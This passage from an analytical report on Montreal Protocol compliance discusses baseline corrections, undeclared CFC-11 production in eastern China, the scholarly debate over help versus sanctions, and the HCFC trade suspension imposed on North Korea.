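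The lighter procedure is convenient for small errors, but lowering reported consumption by 100,000 tonnes has the same effect on an overrun as raising the limit by 100,000 tonnes. Six of the eight resolved cases in the table were resolved by lowering reported consumption. In its July report, the committee explained Zambia's error but not the other five. Mozambique must have cut its figure by at least 528,927 tonnes, or 45 per cent, to come within its limit. A correction that large should require the same documents as a change to the baseline.

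### What a party must show to change its baseline

The parties set out the evidence for a baseline change in decision XV/19. A party must:

- name the year or years it wants to correct;
- explain why the existing figures are wrong;
- explain why the new ones are right, including how it collected and verified them;
- supply supporting documents.

Acceptable documents include import licences, invoices, shipping and customs papers, and survey reports. A party can add information about its economy, consumption trends and business activity in the sector. Unlike Kyoto's reviewers, the committee does not substitute its own estimate.

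Belize shows how the process works when the records exist. It reported 1,137,903 tonnes for 2021, but only 73,601 for 2020 and 121,648 for 2022. The government compared invoices, packing lists and licences with its own spreadsheets and found that it had converted units incorrectly. The corrected 2021 figure was 112,035 tonnes. The secretariat also worked through the documents and reached the same amounts. In July 2026 the committee recommended that the parties approve the change, which lowers Belize's baseline by 67 per cent, from about 506,000 tonnes to about 167,000.

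Mali asked for an increase of 273.5 per cent and supported the request only with signed declarations from importers. It told the secretariat that conflict since 2012 had made invoices and customs records unavailable. Mali had no money for a survey when it compiled its first figures, and its import licensing did not work fully in the baseline years. A later survey produced a much higher consumption figure, partly by extrapolating to sectors it had not covered.

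This account plausibly explains why the first figures were too low, but it doesn't establish the right ones. Importers would also benefit from a higher limit, so their word alone is weak evidence. The committee asked for more documents by 15 September 2026. Even full approval would leave Mali out of compliance for 2024. It reported 1,773,126 tonnes, almost a fifth more than the requested baseline of about 1,494,000.

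The committee does accept imperfect records. A fire at Guinea's customs office had destroyed permits and customs records, and importers could not find some invoices from the pandemic. But the importers' reports gave the number of cylinders, the chemicals in them and their weight, and the secretariat's total matched Guinea's. Some members asked why Guinea should succeed when Armenia had not. Others replied that the gaps in Armenia's evidence were much larger.

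Armenia wants its baseline raised by 56 per cent. It belongs to a customs union with Russia and other neighbours and does not monitor trade within it. Its representative estimated that 90 per cent of purchases had gone through two online marketplaces based in Russia. One marketplace could trace only seven tonnes of refrigerant (actual weight, not carbon dioxide equivalent) delivered over about five years, and the other supplied no data. Armenia therefore relied on a survey of users. One committee member objected that a survey of equipment and stocks can give a very different figure from consumption as the treaty defines it. An air conditioner filled in 2018 still contains refrigerant in 2021 but adds nothing to that year's imports.

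After considering the request at four meetings, the committee suggested an independent verification paid for by the Multilateral Fund. An outside expert will interview customs officers and importers and check the records, with results due in 2027. This is slow, but it gives a country with poor records an alternative to resubmitting the same papers.

### When the overrun is real

Saint Vincent and the Grenadines did not dispute its consumption or its baseline. It used 45,975 tonnes of HFCs in 2024, against a limit of 25,280. A volcano had erupted there in 2021, during the pandemic. The economy shrank and then recovered quickly, with new hotels, a port and rebuilt schools and clinics, all of which needed cooling.

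Decision XV/19 is for figures that are wrong. The government's figures for 2020 to 2022 were only unusually low, though it could reasonably say that those years were a poor basis for a limit. The parties had separately decided to defer judgement on certain countries whose baselines the pandemic had affected, which is why Saint Lucia, a nearby island 25 per cent over its limit, has no finding against it. A treaty that sets limits from past activity probably needs a rule for abnormal years, so that governments don't have to claim that unusually low figures are wrong.

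Saint Vincent restricted imports in January 2025, and its consumption that year fell to 17,599 tonnes, well within the limit. But the restrictions made it hard to service existing equipment, and the government raised its import quota again. Its current plan allows 36,002 tonnes in 2026, which would exceed the limit again, and returns the country to compliance in 2027. If the committee had closed the case after 2025, it would have to reopen it after 2026.

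Israel's case was also clear from the start, because the government reported the breach itself. During the war, it had lifted its HCFC import limits for defence and medical uses. Consumption in 2024 was 4.33 tonnes, weighted by damage to the ozone layer, against a limit of 1.60. It fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025.

### What the late reports contained

In 2025 the committee named four parties for not reporting their 2024 data. All but Armenia had filed by July 2026, and the three late reports revealed no overruns.

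Three countries are too few to generalise from, but the committee's papers allow a slightly larger test. When the committee's 2025 meeting opened, 13 parties had not reported for 2024. Twelve have since reported, and one of them, Cabo Verde, has a possible overrun. It reported 108,546 tonnes against a limit of 38,791 and did not answer the secretariat's letters in April and June 2026. Of the 185 parties that reported earlier, 15 are on the July 2026 list of possible overruns. The rate is about 8 per cent in both groups, so in this small sample late reports were no more likely than earlier ones to show a possible overrun.

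Armenia's missing report is harder to interpret because the country has also asked to change its baseline. The same consumption could be an overrun under the current baseline but comply with the requested one, so a country in this position has some reason to delay reporting. The committee has not suggested that Armenia is delaying for this reason, and Armenia's trouble in tracking imports would also explain the missing report.

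### Errors that help and errors that hurt

The best argument for allowing corrections is that early figures are often poor. In the baseline years, many countries did not yet license HFC imports, and customs codes could not always identify individual chemicals. Morocco's figure for 2022 left out mixtures. Without corrections, a country that missed half its imports in 2021 would have too low a limit for decades, and one that double-counted would keep an allowance it should not have. Governments would also have a reason to report a high first figure if they knew it was final.

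Governments may look hardest for errors when finding one would help them. Of the 11 countries whose HFC baseline data the parties revised in November 2025, ten raised their consumption figures and Brazil lowered its own. Nigeria's average for the three baseline years doubled, from about 9.5 million tonnes to 19.3 million.

That imbalance also has an innocent explanation. If licensing was incomplete, officials would have missed more imports than they invented, so honest corrections would mostly raise the figures. Some countries asked for increases they did not need at the time. Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and Somalia were all within their old limits in 2024. Somalia, which wants to almost triple its 2022 figure, would still benefit later from a higher baseline, because future limits are percentages of it. But according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, Somalia has agreed to keep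 its planned 2029 consumption target even if the increase is approved, which removes much of the immediate benefit.

Belize's request is the clearest evidence that governments sometimes report errors that were in their favour, since the correction cut its baseline by about two-thirds. Brazil's correction lowered its baseline by about 3.4 million tonnes, nearly twice Guinea's entire baseline. But Belize's 2021 figure was so far out of line that somebody would probably have questioned it eventually, and neither case shows how many countries have noticed a smaller error in their favour and not reported it.

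The procedure also favours corrections that help the country, because the secretariat sends its letters about overruns to countries whose figures are above a limit. A country that counts imports twice may receive a letter, while one that omits half its imports appears compliant and does not. The secretariat does not query a figure just under the limit. Angola reported 3,877,981 tonnes for 2024, only 19 below its limit, and Botswana was 143 below. Both figures may be correct, since a government can set its import quotas at the limit and importers can use them in full, but checking only the overruns would never test this.

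Guinea's case suggests a partial remedy. The committee asked it to correct its HCFC data as well as its HFC data. The HFC correction added about 437,000 tonnes to its baseline and the HCFC correction removed about 465,000, leaving the baseline slightly lower than before. As a general rule, a committee could check all the baseline years of any party that asks for one correction, and accept whatever the result is. It could also check a random sample of countries that haven't asked for a correction.

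Such checks would cost money, and governments have not agreed on how to improve the existing ones. In November 2026 the parties negotiated over better licensing systems and data reporting but, according to the Ozone Secretariat, put off a decision until the following year. India and a smaller group of developing countries are still reporting figures for 2024 to 2026, the baseline years that will determine their HFC limits. Those limits don't start until 2028, so a figure that is too high can't put a country in breach now and will give it a higher limit later.

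## Looking for what nobody declared

A party that reports zero for a banned chemical gets no letter from the Montreal secretariat. By measuring the air, scientists discovered that from about 2013 somebody was making large amounts of CFC-11, which the parties had agreed to stop producing by 2010. Reported production had stayed close to zero worldwide.

### A gas that disappeared too slowly

CFC-11 lasts for decades, and natural processes destroy only about 1.7 per cent of what is in the atmosphere each year. If nobody released any more, its concentration would fall at that rate. Any slower fall means that new gas is replacing some of what is lost:

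emissions = amount destroyed − decrease in the amount in the air

Between 2002 and 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 fell by 0.85 per cent a year, so new emissions were replacing about half of the loss. These emissions were known to come from old products, mostly insulating foam, which still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008 and were slowly leaking it. With no new production, the leak should have shrunk over time.

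Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 was falling by only about 0.4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2017. They estimated that emissions had averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 from 2014 to 2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

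Changes in air circulation could account for part of this. Sunlight destroys CFC-11 high in the atmosphere, so if less of the gas reaches that height, its concentration falls more slowly even when emissions are steady. Simulations based on recorded weather suggested that these changes might explain up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

Two other observations were harder to explain without new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions did. The Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. After 2012, CFC-11 levels there began to rise and fall with those of other industrial gases, which had already moved together every autumn since 2009.

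Old foam was an unlikely source. Demolishing old buildings does release CFC-11, but emissions should then have risen first in the rich countries that used most of it in the 1970s, and US emissions fell between 2008 and 2014. Old products would also have had to leak twice as fast as they had 15 years earlier. Some chemical plants make a little CFC-11 by accident, but probably not enough to matter. That left unreported new production. According to Dialogue Earth, the treaty's technical panel also thought this was the most likely explanation, but it did not conclude who was responsible.

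### Tracing the source to eastern China

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country the gas came from. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used frequent readings from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used computer models of the winds to work out what emissions upwind would produce those readings.

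They found that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. This increase came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They found no significant increase anywhere else they could check, but many parts of the world had no suitable station nearby. The rest of the global rise, perhaps half of it, therefore could not be located.

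The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) had meanwhile approached the companies that make the foam. Its report *Blowing It* (2018), published in July, two months after the first atmospheric study, described the use of CFC-11 in Chinese building insulation as widespread. EIA had evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces, and its discussions with executives suggested that the practice was common throughout the industry. Laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in three foam samples from these factories, according to *Crackdown on illegal CFCs* (2018), an article by the Australasian trade body VASA.

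EIA chose the companies itself, so its sample can't show what share of the industry used CFC-11. But its investigators could find out who was buying the gas and what for, which weather models can't show.

### Why the national reports showed nothing

A ministry compiles its report from the output of factories it knows about and the shipments that customs officers record. A secret factory is not on the ministry's list, and if it sells only to foam makers in the same country, customs officers have no shipments to record. The ministry therefore reports zero production, imports and exports, which makes consumption zero too. The form can be complete and on time, and it will match the previous year's. The secretariat would have no reason to question it, because a country complying with a ban would also report zero.

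The factories were also hard to find. Space Daily's *China to beef up CFC inspections as UN investigates illegal emissions* reports that, according to EIA's investigation, inspectors rarely visited the foam factories, and owners and managers easily hid the evidence when inspectors came.

The main raw material, carbon tetrachloride, was easier to get than a banned chemical should be. It also depletes ozone, but legal chemical plants produce it as a by-product, and the Protocol does not count production for use as "feedstock", meaning a chemical that a factory turns into something else. In 2023, countries reported making 222,190 tonnes of the main CFCs, 99.7 per cent of it as feedstock, according to EIA (2025), a briefing for the treaty's parties. A committee that reads only national totals can't tell whether all of this feedstock went where the producers said it would.

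None of this shows whether the Chinese government knew about the factories. Officials would have reported zero whether they were protecting the factories or had never heard of them.

### The crackdown and the fall in emissions

At a meeting of the treaty's working group in Vienna in July 2018, China promised to cooperate but, according to EIA, was not yet convinced that anyone was making or using CFC-11 illegally. That month, its environment ministry demolished two secret factories.

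The Chinese government's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system*, published by UNEP in 2019, describes two sites. One, behind a seafood processing workshop in Liaoning province, had two sets of production equipment and 145 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride, but inspectors found no production records. The other was in a machinery company's idle plant in Henan. In May 2019 the authorities destroyed a third site, also in Henan, in a resin maker's unused workshop.

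The three sites held about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 and enough carbon tetrachloride to make roughly 220 tonnes more. Together, that is about 2 per cent of one year's extra global emissions. These amounts were only what was in stock when the sites were raided, so the factories' annual output could have been much larger, but there were probably other factories that nobody found.

The inspections of foam makers and their suppliers were also hard to reconcile with EIA's findings. Between August and October 2018, officials visited 1,172 companies and tested products from 394 of them. They fined six companies, 1.5 per cent of those tested, a total of 1.4 million yuan for using CFC-11. Industry executives had called the practice common. EIA may have happened to find the worst offenders, but companies also had time to switch chemicals or clear their stores, because the inspections began after its report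 had made headlines. In a second round in 2019, officials tested products from 322 companies and sent samples from 37 to laboratories for retesting.

China also began to watch the supply of raw material. From June 2019 the ministry stationed teams at all 16 companies that produced carbon tetrachloride as a by-product, and it ordered such companies to install meters that measure their output continuously. This was probably a better use of inspectors than searching for hidden workshops, because the ministry had only 16 companies to watch and already knew where they were.

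Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, estimated from atmospheric measurements that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, about the level of 2008–2012. Reductions in eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (± 30 percentage points) of the fall from the 2014–2017 average. The fall came before the pandemic, and they attribute it mainly to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the hemispheres had started to shrink around the middle of 2018, although winds make the exact timing uncertain. That was before the wide inspections began, so the publicity may have frightened some producers into stopping.

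### A breach without a case

The treaty's working group discussed the matter in Vienna, and its technical and scientific panels investigated. At the Meeting of the Parties in Quito in November 2018, governments promised to hand over all the data they had on illegal CFC-11, as Battesti (2018) reported. They also told the secretariat to consider with the Multilateral Fund how to respond to illegal production, according to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*.

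The Implementation Committee played a much smaller part. In 2019 the secretariat sent it a note about illegal production and trade in general, and about gaps in the procedure for dealing with them. There is no sign that the committee ever opened a formal case over CFC-11. A government could have brought one, but the secretariat normally starts from the figures parties report, and these showed nothing wrong. According to EIA's summary of the secretariat's analysis, the committee considers production only if a party has reported it and the reported amount is over the limit.

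A secretariat review in the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's July 2025 report covers cases the committee considered between July 2015 and October 2024, a period that includes most of the CFC-11 episode. According to the review, the parties found only five countries in breach of their limits in those cases. The review does not name the five, but if the committee looked only at reported amounts, none of the findings can have been about the hidden CFC-11 production.

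The CFC-11 production that never became a case was large. Foam holds much of its CFC-11 for years, so emissions reflect only part of what factories have made. In their second study, Montzka and colleagues estimated that unreported production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Israel's HCFC overrun in 2024, which did become a case, was 2.73 tonnes when weighted by damage to the ozone layer. Weighted the same way, the lowest estimate for CFC-11 is about nine thousand times as large.

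The hidden production was an overrun, and the zeros that concealed it were wrong declarations. It would have belonged in both columns of a count of the committee's cases, but it appears in neither.

Governments have discussed the gaps in the procedure ever since, including at a workshop in 2023 and an informal meeting in November 2025. But they have not reviewed the procedure itself, although they agreed in 1998 to do so by the end of 2003. EIA points out that this review is now more than twenty years overdue.

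### The HFC-23 gap

As with CFC-11, scientists have found more HFC-23 in the atmosphere than countries' reports imply. Factories produce HFC-23 as a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and they can burn it instead of releasing it. The difference between the amount a country reports generating and the amount it reports destroying should be roughly what escaped.

A factory may have switched off its incinerator, or the gas may come from a source that nobody has counted. Bookkeeping could also explain part of the mismatch. The NRDC, an American environmental group, reports that the parties changed some reporting forms to clarify how to enter HFC-23 that a factory produces in one year and destroys in the next. They also left the "relevant" countries to investigate themselves, encouraging them to look for reasons for the underreporting and inviting them to monitor the gas in the air.

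### What the stations can and cannot show

Atmospheric measurements showed that someone was releasing CFC-11, roughly how much and, within range of the Korean and Japanese stations, roughly where. They could not identify a factory or its owner, or even show where factories made the gas, because a chemical made in one province can escape in another. Producers lose an estimated 4 to 10 per cent of their output, whereas foam makers can lose 17 to 50 per cent of the gas while making the foam. This may be why the demolished factories were in Liaoning and Henan, although emissions had risen mainly around Shandong and Hebei.

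Measurements also come late. Emissions rose from about 2013, but the first study to report the rise did not appear until May 2018. By early 2020, the illegal production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 stored in products, mostly foam. That gas will leak for years, so some future emissions will come from old breaches.

The largest gap in monitoring is geographical. There were too few stations to locate the part of the CFC-11 increase that did not come from eastern China, and a similar breach in a region with no station nearby would be just as hard to trace. IISD has described an EU-supported pilot project to find the gaps and suggest sites for new stations.

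New stations are starting to receive funding. By July 2026 the Multilateral Fund had set aside US$9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects, according to the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee, and US$1.8 million to keep three other planned stations running. The Fund's executive committee approved projects worth more than US$111 million at the same meeting, so monitoring is still a small part of its work. New stations will need several years of readings before anyone can recognise an unusual rise. China planned to start monitoring with its own network in 2022, but outsiders can use those readings to check China's declarations only if the government publishes them.

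### What a short list of overruns can prove

Suppose one committee's sources reveal nine in ten overruns, and another's reveal only one in ten. Both committees will have nine cases if the first one's parties commit ten overruns and the second one's commit ninety. Nobody can tell much about how well parties behave from the number of cases without also knowing how likely each overrun was to come to light.

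The committee had almost no chance of learning about secret CFC-11 production from national reports. It had no case either when emissions were at their highest in the mid-2010s or after they had fallen by a quarter in 2019. Anyone judging the ban by the committee's caseload would have seen no difference between those years.

This does not mean that the parties' reports are generally false. The same network of stations found that another chemical, CFC-113, was declining worldwide in a way that fitted the end of production. For that gas, the absence of cases is better evidence of compliance, because scientists had a second way to look for a breach. However, a worldwide average can hide an unexpected regional source. The global decline of CFC-12 also looked normal, but readings from South Korea and Japan later showed that eastern China had emitted more of it than expected after 2013, possibly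 in connection with making CFC-11.

Smuggling has no equivalent check. The secretariat does not treat illegal trade as a compliance issue, and smuggled gas is missing from a country's import figures. A 2019 survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hesse, cited by EIA, found that about a quarter of the HFC-134a they used was illegal. Atmospheric measurements can't distinguish that gas from legal HFC-134a once it leaks. Distant stations also can't detect activities that release no distinctive gas, such as shipping hazardous waste or training an AI model, so a compliance body for those would need another source of information besides the declarations.

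## Choosing between help, pressure and sanctions

A committee that finds a failure can offer the party money and training, question its officials, or threaten to take something away. The right choice depends on why the party failed. Scholars have disagreed since the 1990s about whether governments that break treaties are mostly unable or unwilling to comply.

### Two accounts of why states fail

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars of international law, made the case for help in *On Compliance* (1993) and *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argue that governments choose their treaties and negotiate for terms they can accept. Officials then follow the rules by default, because reconsidering every obligation each time it came up would take a lot of time and effort. They conclude that deliberate cheating is uncommon, and that most breaches happen because the treaty is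 unclear, because the government lacks the staff, money or authority to carry it out, or because the required changes take years.

Penalties do not remove any of these causes. Sanctions also burden the states that impose them, and governments seldom agree to use them. Chayes and Chayes recommend clearer rules, published information about each party's performance, technical help, and repeated requests for an explanation. They regard those requests as a form of pressure, since a government needs the goodwill of the other parties. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, where about half the parties at first failed to report fully. The treaty's experts found that most of these were developing countries that could not do so without help.

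George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that states mostly comply and that sanctions are rare, but not that sanctions are therefore unnecessary. Their argument depends on a treaty's "depth", which is how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Shallow treaties are easy to keep, so a good record under them is little evidence of how states would behave under deep ones. The record is also selective, because governments tend not to sign deep treaties they can't enforce.

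The reasoning fits in one line. A government that thinks only of its own costs will comply if:

chance of discovery × cost of the penalty > gain from cheating

Under a shallow treaty, a country gains almost nothing by breaking the rules, so almost any penalty is enough to deter it. If a stricter limit would cost a country's industry $20 million and the chance of discovery is one in four, the penalty has to exceed $80 million. A committee that had only supervised shallow limits would have no experience of needing penalties this large.

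### Which account fits the missing reports

If Chayes and Chayes are right, missing reports should come mainly from governments with weak administrations, especially soon after a duty begins, and late reports should usually prove harmless. The early Montreal figures fit this well. Victor reports that in 1994, 51 developing countries and only nine others were late with their baseline data. Some governments may also have misunderstood the rules, since many sent estimates after the committee repeatedly reminded parties that an estimate would satisfy the duty.

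Recent reports show the same pattern. In November 2024 the parties to the Montreal Protocol found eight countries in breach because they had not sent all their data for 2023. The protocol's Implementation Committee recorded that seven of them had sent the missing data by July 2025, and that all seven except North Korea had stayed within their limits.

Poverty doesn't explain every case. Iceland was one of the eight, and it was late again the next year. Nine non-developing countries had overdue data in 1994, and Luxembourg was the only one that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A decade later, it was years late with a Kyoto report. A small government can have enough money but too few staff. It can also decide that a form is not urgent, and neither treaty imposed a heavy penalty for lateness.

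Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about compliance in general also applies to reporting. Filling in a form is much easier than closing a factory, so a high filing rate is weak evidence that governments would keep to a costly limit. Their warning is also relevant to the first HFC limits. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) states that HFC consumption in developing countries started falling in 2023, a year before most of them had any limit. Some may have been preparing for the limits, but others probably had to do little to meet the first target.

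The Montreal Protocol as a whole was not shallow, since governments have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Both sides can claim this success, because the Protocol combined money for developing countries with trade restrictions against states that did not join. The hidden CFC-11 production fits the enforcement account better, because factories could gain from breaking a strict ban and were unlikely to be caught.

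States that take on strict obligations may resist strict supervision. Patrick Széll, who chaired the group that designed the Montreal procedure, observed that stricter obligations tended to come with weaker supervision. Victor agreed, noting that countries that doubted they could comply had helped to weaken the procedure. Enforcement may therefore be hardest to negotiate for strict obligations, where Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would say it is most needed.

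### The summonses of 1993 and 1994

In 1993 the Montreal committee invited nine parties to explain why they had persistently failed to report baseline data. Six came, and five (Belarus, Iran, Maldives, Syria and Ukraine) supplied data at the meeting or shortly before it.

Four of the six countries that attended the committee meeting supplied data, as did one of the three that stayed away. That one was Maldives, whose data had just arrived, according to a UN official at the meeting. Having to face the committee in person therefore can't explain why all five reported.

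The committee repeated the exercise in October 1994 with seven parties. Lebanon and Swaziland did not attend. Algeria, Iran and Syria said they had recently sent what was needed, while Antigua and Barbuda and the Central African Republic described their problems and gave dates for reporting. Iran and Syria were among the previous year's successes, so what they supplied in 1993 was presumably incomplete.

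Over the two years, the committee sent 16 invitations and got data in eight cases. Victor thinks the meetings gave officials a deadline, which is plausible because so much of the data arrived just before them. But the committee invited all the worst offenders, so there is no similar group of uninvited countries to compare them with. Some of those invited were already running projects to collect the data and might have reported that year anyway.

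Belarus and Ukraine help a little in separating the effect of questioning from the effect of funding. Neither counted as a developing country, so neither could draw on the Multilateral Fund, and the Fund's money can't explain their reports.

Victor gave the Fund's money much more credit than the committee's questions for getting developing countries to report, mainly because those with long-standing programmes had all reported their baselines by 1995. But a government organised enough to run a programme for several years may also be better at reporting. Still, consultants paid by the Fund often compiled the figures themselves, so in those cases the money contributed directly to the reports.

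### Tying money and trade to reports

In 1994 the parties decided that a developing country would lose its funding if it still had not reported baseline data a year after projects to strengthen its administration were under way and the Fund had approved its programme. The rule therefore applied only to governments that had already received help.

Mauritania was the first test. In late 1995 the committee recommended withdrawing its status as a developing country under the Protocol, which would have taken away both its access to the Fund and its extra ten years for the main phase-outs. Mauritania supplied the data within days, before the parties could vote.

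The timing makes this the clearest case of a threat working, but it is only one case. Mauritania could respond within a few days because it could produce the figures quickly, perhaps because of earlier help. A country with no figures to send could not have done so, however serious the threat. The threat also did not make Mauritania permanently punctual. In July 2026 the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee listed it among the six countries that had missed the deadline for HFC baseline data. The Central African Republic, one of the countries summoned in 1994, was also on the list.

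Questioning alone did not get full data from Russia, a large producer of the controlled chemicals. For years, Russia did not answer requests even for estimates of some of its data. In 1995 it needed money for its phase-out from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The Facility was waiting for the committee to approve Russia's plan, and the committee insisted on seeing the data first. Russia then supplied its full baseline. However, many observers privately doubted that the figures were accurate, and nobody had an independent way to check them.

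Trade had a similar effect on countries outside the treaty. A non-member could escape the Protocol's trade restrictions by sending data showing that it kept to the limits. By August 1993, 22 states had sent data, and the committee had accepted the data of 13. None of the 22 had a duty to report as a party, while many parties with that duty reported late. The 22 presumably applied because they expected to qualify, so their response doesn't show how a government with bad figures would have behaved.

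Governments also have a reason to recheck a number once money depends on it. A developing country kept its special terms only if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main CFCs and halons per person. In 1995, five developing countries were above that threshold. Kuwait then reported a typing error in its halon data, and Lebanon replaced the UN's estimate of its population with another. These changes put both countries below the threshold. Either correction may have been right, but a committee that ties large benefits to a figure should expect such corrections and have someone to check them.

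Victor suggested extending the condition to annual reports, with two or three years' grace, but warned against using it too freely. Strict conditions on International Monetary Fund loans had led to distrust and evasion, and a developing country that lost its funding might leave the treaty and keep making the chemicals. The threat also doesn't work on a country such as Iceland, which takes no money from the treaty's own fund. For such countries, a committee has to threaten something else they value, as Greece valued its access to the Kyoto carbon market, or rely on embarrassment. Embarrassment seems to have worked on some of the silent parties under the Paris Agreement.

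### North Korea: from a rounding error to a trade ban

North Korea's case is different because the country supplied the figures that put it in breach. The government told the secretariat in April 2019 that it could no longer meet its reduction target for HCFCs, the older refrigerants, and governments discussed the problem that July, according to IISD. In 2020 the parties found North Korea in breach for 2019 and accepted a plan for it to return to compliance by 2023.

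The table compares what North Korea reported with what it was allowed. The limits for 2021 and 2023 come from its plan, and those for 2024 from the Protocol. All amounts are in tonnes weighted by damage to the ozone layer.

| Year | Production reported | Production allowed | Consumption reported | Consumption allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24.81 | 24.80 | 58.03 | 58.00 |
| 2023 | 24.77 | 0 | 57.76 | 33.20 |
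| 2024 | 21.61 | 17.9 | 51.43 | 50.7 |

North Korea kept to the plan in 2020 and 2022. Its excess in 2021 was tiny, and a short letter might have settled the matter. The committee asked for an explanation in five successive recommendations, and the secretariat sent repeated reminders. The full meeting of the parties cautioned North Korea in 2020, 2023 and 2024 that it could lose its right to trade in HCFCs if it did not return to compliance.

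A North Korean representative finally appeared in July 2025. He told the committee that outside help with factories for substitute chemicals had stopped in 2014, and that his government had made its plan conditional on receiving money and technology. It had received neither, and he blamed organisations that "politicized international cooperation". The committee members asked him no questions. They gave North Korea until 15 September to explain the later overruns and send a new plan, and warned that they would otherwise ask the parties to consider trade measures.

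No explanation or plan arrived in time. In November 2025 the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and other parties, as the Montreal Protocol Meeting of the Parties' *Decision XXXVII/12* sets out. The suspension lasts until the country's reported data show that it is back within its limits, unless the parties decide otherwise. The Protocol's list of possible responses begins with assistance and cautions and ends with the suspension of rights. The parties had adopted it in 1992, and this was the first time they had used its last item. (In 1995 they had tried to restrict Russia's exports, over Russia's objection, but in ambiguous terms.)

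The parties were punishing North Korea for refusing to deal with the committee as well as for an overrun. In 2024 North Korea exceeded its consumption limit by 0.73 tonnes and Israel exceeded its own by 2.73 tonnes, yet by July 2026 Israel had faced no suspension, so the size of the overrun doesn't explain the penalty. North Korea had also exceeded its production limit and missed its targets in earlier years. But Israel had explained its breach and sent a plan, whereas in their decision on North Korea, the parties complained that it had sent neither an explanation nor a revised plan.

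### What the suspension could achieve

North Korea replied in December 2025 that the suspension was "wholly unacceptable", but said it would continue to carry out its obligations. In July 2026 its diplomats told the secretariat that the country could not return to compliance because UN Security Council sanctions had blocked the technical and financial help promised to developing countries under the Protocol.

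UNEP and the UN's industrial development agency confirmed much of this, telling the committee that their HCFC projects in North Korea had stopped because of the sanctions. The Montreal Protocol Meeting of the Parties' *Decision XXXII/6* accepted the plan in 2020 but called for work on the phase-out only as far as Security Council resolutions allowed. The parties had therefore accepted a plan that depended, in North Korea's view, on help they could not deliver.

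This is a good example of the incapacity that Chayes and Chayes describe, but incapacity can't explain everything. A government that could compile its production figures could also have sent a correction for 0.03 tonnes. UNEP could offer information and places at meetings despite the sanctions, but North Korea had not asked for them. North Korea also reduced production by 13 per cent and consumption by 11 per cent between 2023 and 2024 without the aid it said it needed.

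The suspension itself may stop little trade, because no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. Yet North Korea's reported consumption for 2024 exceeded its production by almost 30 tonnes, which implies net imports of that amount. Either someone was supplying North Korea without declaring it, in which case a formal ban may not stop them, or North Korea's figures are wrong.

Even a perfect trade ban would not bring North Korea within the Protocol's limits. Those limits halved for developing countries in 2025, so North Korea is now allowed about 25 tonnes of consumption and 9 of production. If imports stopped and production stayed at its 2024 level, consumption would fall to about 22 tonnes, which is within the limit, but production would still be more than twice its limit. Only the government can reduce production, and it was already under much broader UN sanctions when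 the parties added the trade ban.

After the parties imposed the penalty, the committee again looked for ways to help. In July 2026 it urged North Korea to set up a reliable channel of communication and asked the secretariat to find an intermediary if that failed. It also asked for a summary of what the Security Council's sanctions would allow, and asked whether an online workshop was feasible.

### When an honest report is the evidence

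The parties had no evidence against North Korea except its own reports. If it had sent nothing for 2023 and 2024, the parties would have known only of two missing reports and an excess of a few hundredths of a tonne from 2021. They have never suspended a country's trade for failing to report. Other governments with bad figures could conclude that it is safer not to report.

It is uncertain whether North Korea itself has drawn that conclusion. It had not reported its 2025 data by the committee's meeting in July 2026, but the deadline was 30 September and only 113 parties had filed. A year earlier it had been one of the first 77 to file, and the year before that it had missed the deadline, so its timing varied before there was any sanction. The secretariat said in 2025 that communication with North Korea had become difficult after the parties began to issue cautions, which is a better sign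 of harm. The cautions may have made North Korea less willing to talk, though the dispute over assistance could explain both the cautions and the difficulty.

The terms of the suspension handle non-reporting quite well, because the ban continues until North Korea reports figures within the limits. But the ban would also continue if North Korea honestly reported another overrun, and a false report of compliance might end it.

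Suppose that Verania, the invented country from the first section, would face a trade ban costing it $10 million if it admitted an overrun. If it reported a false figure instead, and outsiders had a one in ten chance of finding out, the expected cost of the same ban would be only $1 million. Honesty would be cheaper only if the total penalty for a discovered false report exceeded $100 million, or $20 million if the chance of discovery were one in two. Better checks therefore do more for honest reporting than a larger penalty for overruns, which would also make telling the truth more expensive.

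A committee can also give parties more reason to report honestly. When a party reports and explains a first overrun, the committee could respond with a plan and an offer of help, as the Montreal committee usually does, and keep penalties for parties that refuse to answer or falsify their figures. To ensure that parties don't fare better by staying silent than by admitting an overrun, it could assume that a party with a missing report exceeded its consumption limit until the party shows otherwise, much as Kyoto's reviewers filled gaps with cautious estimates.

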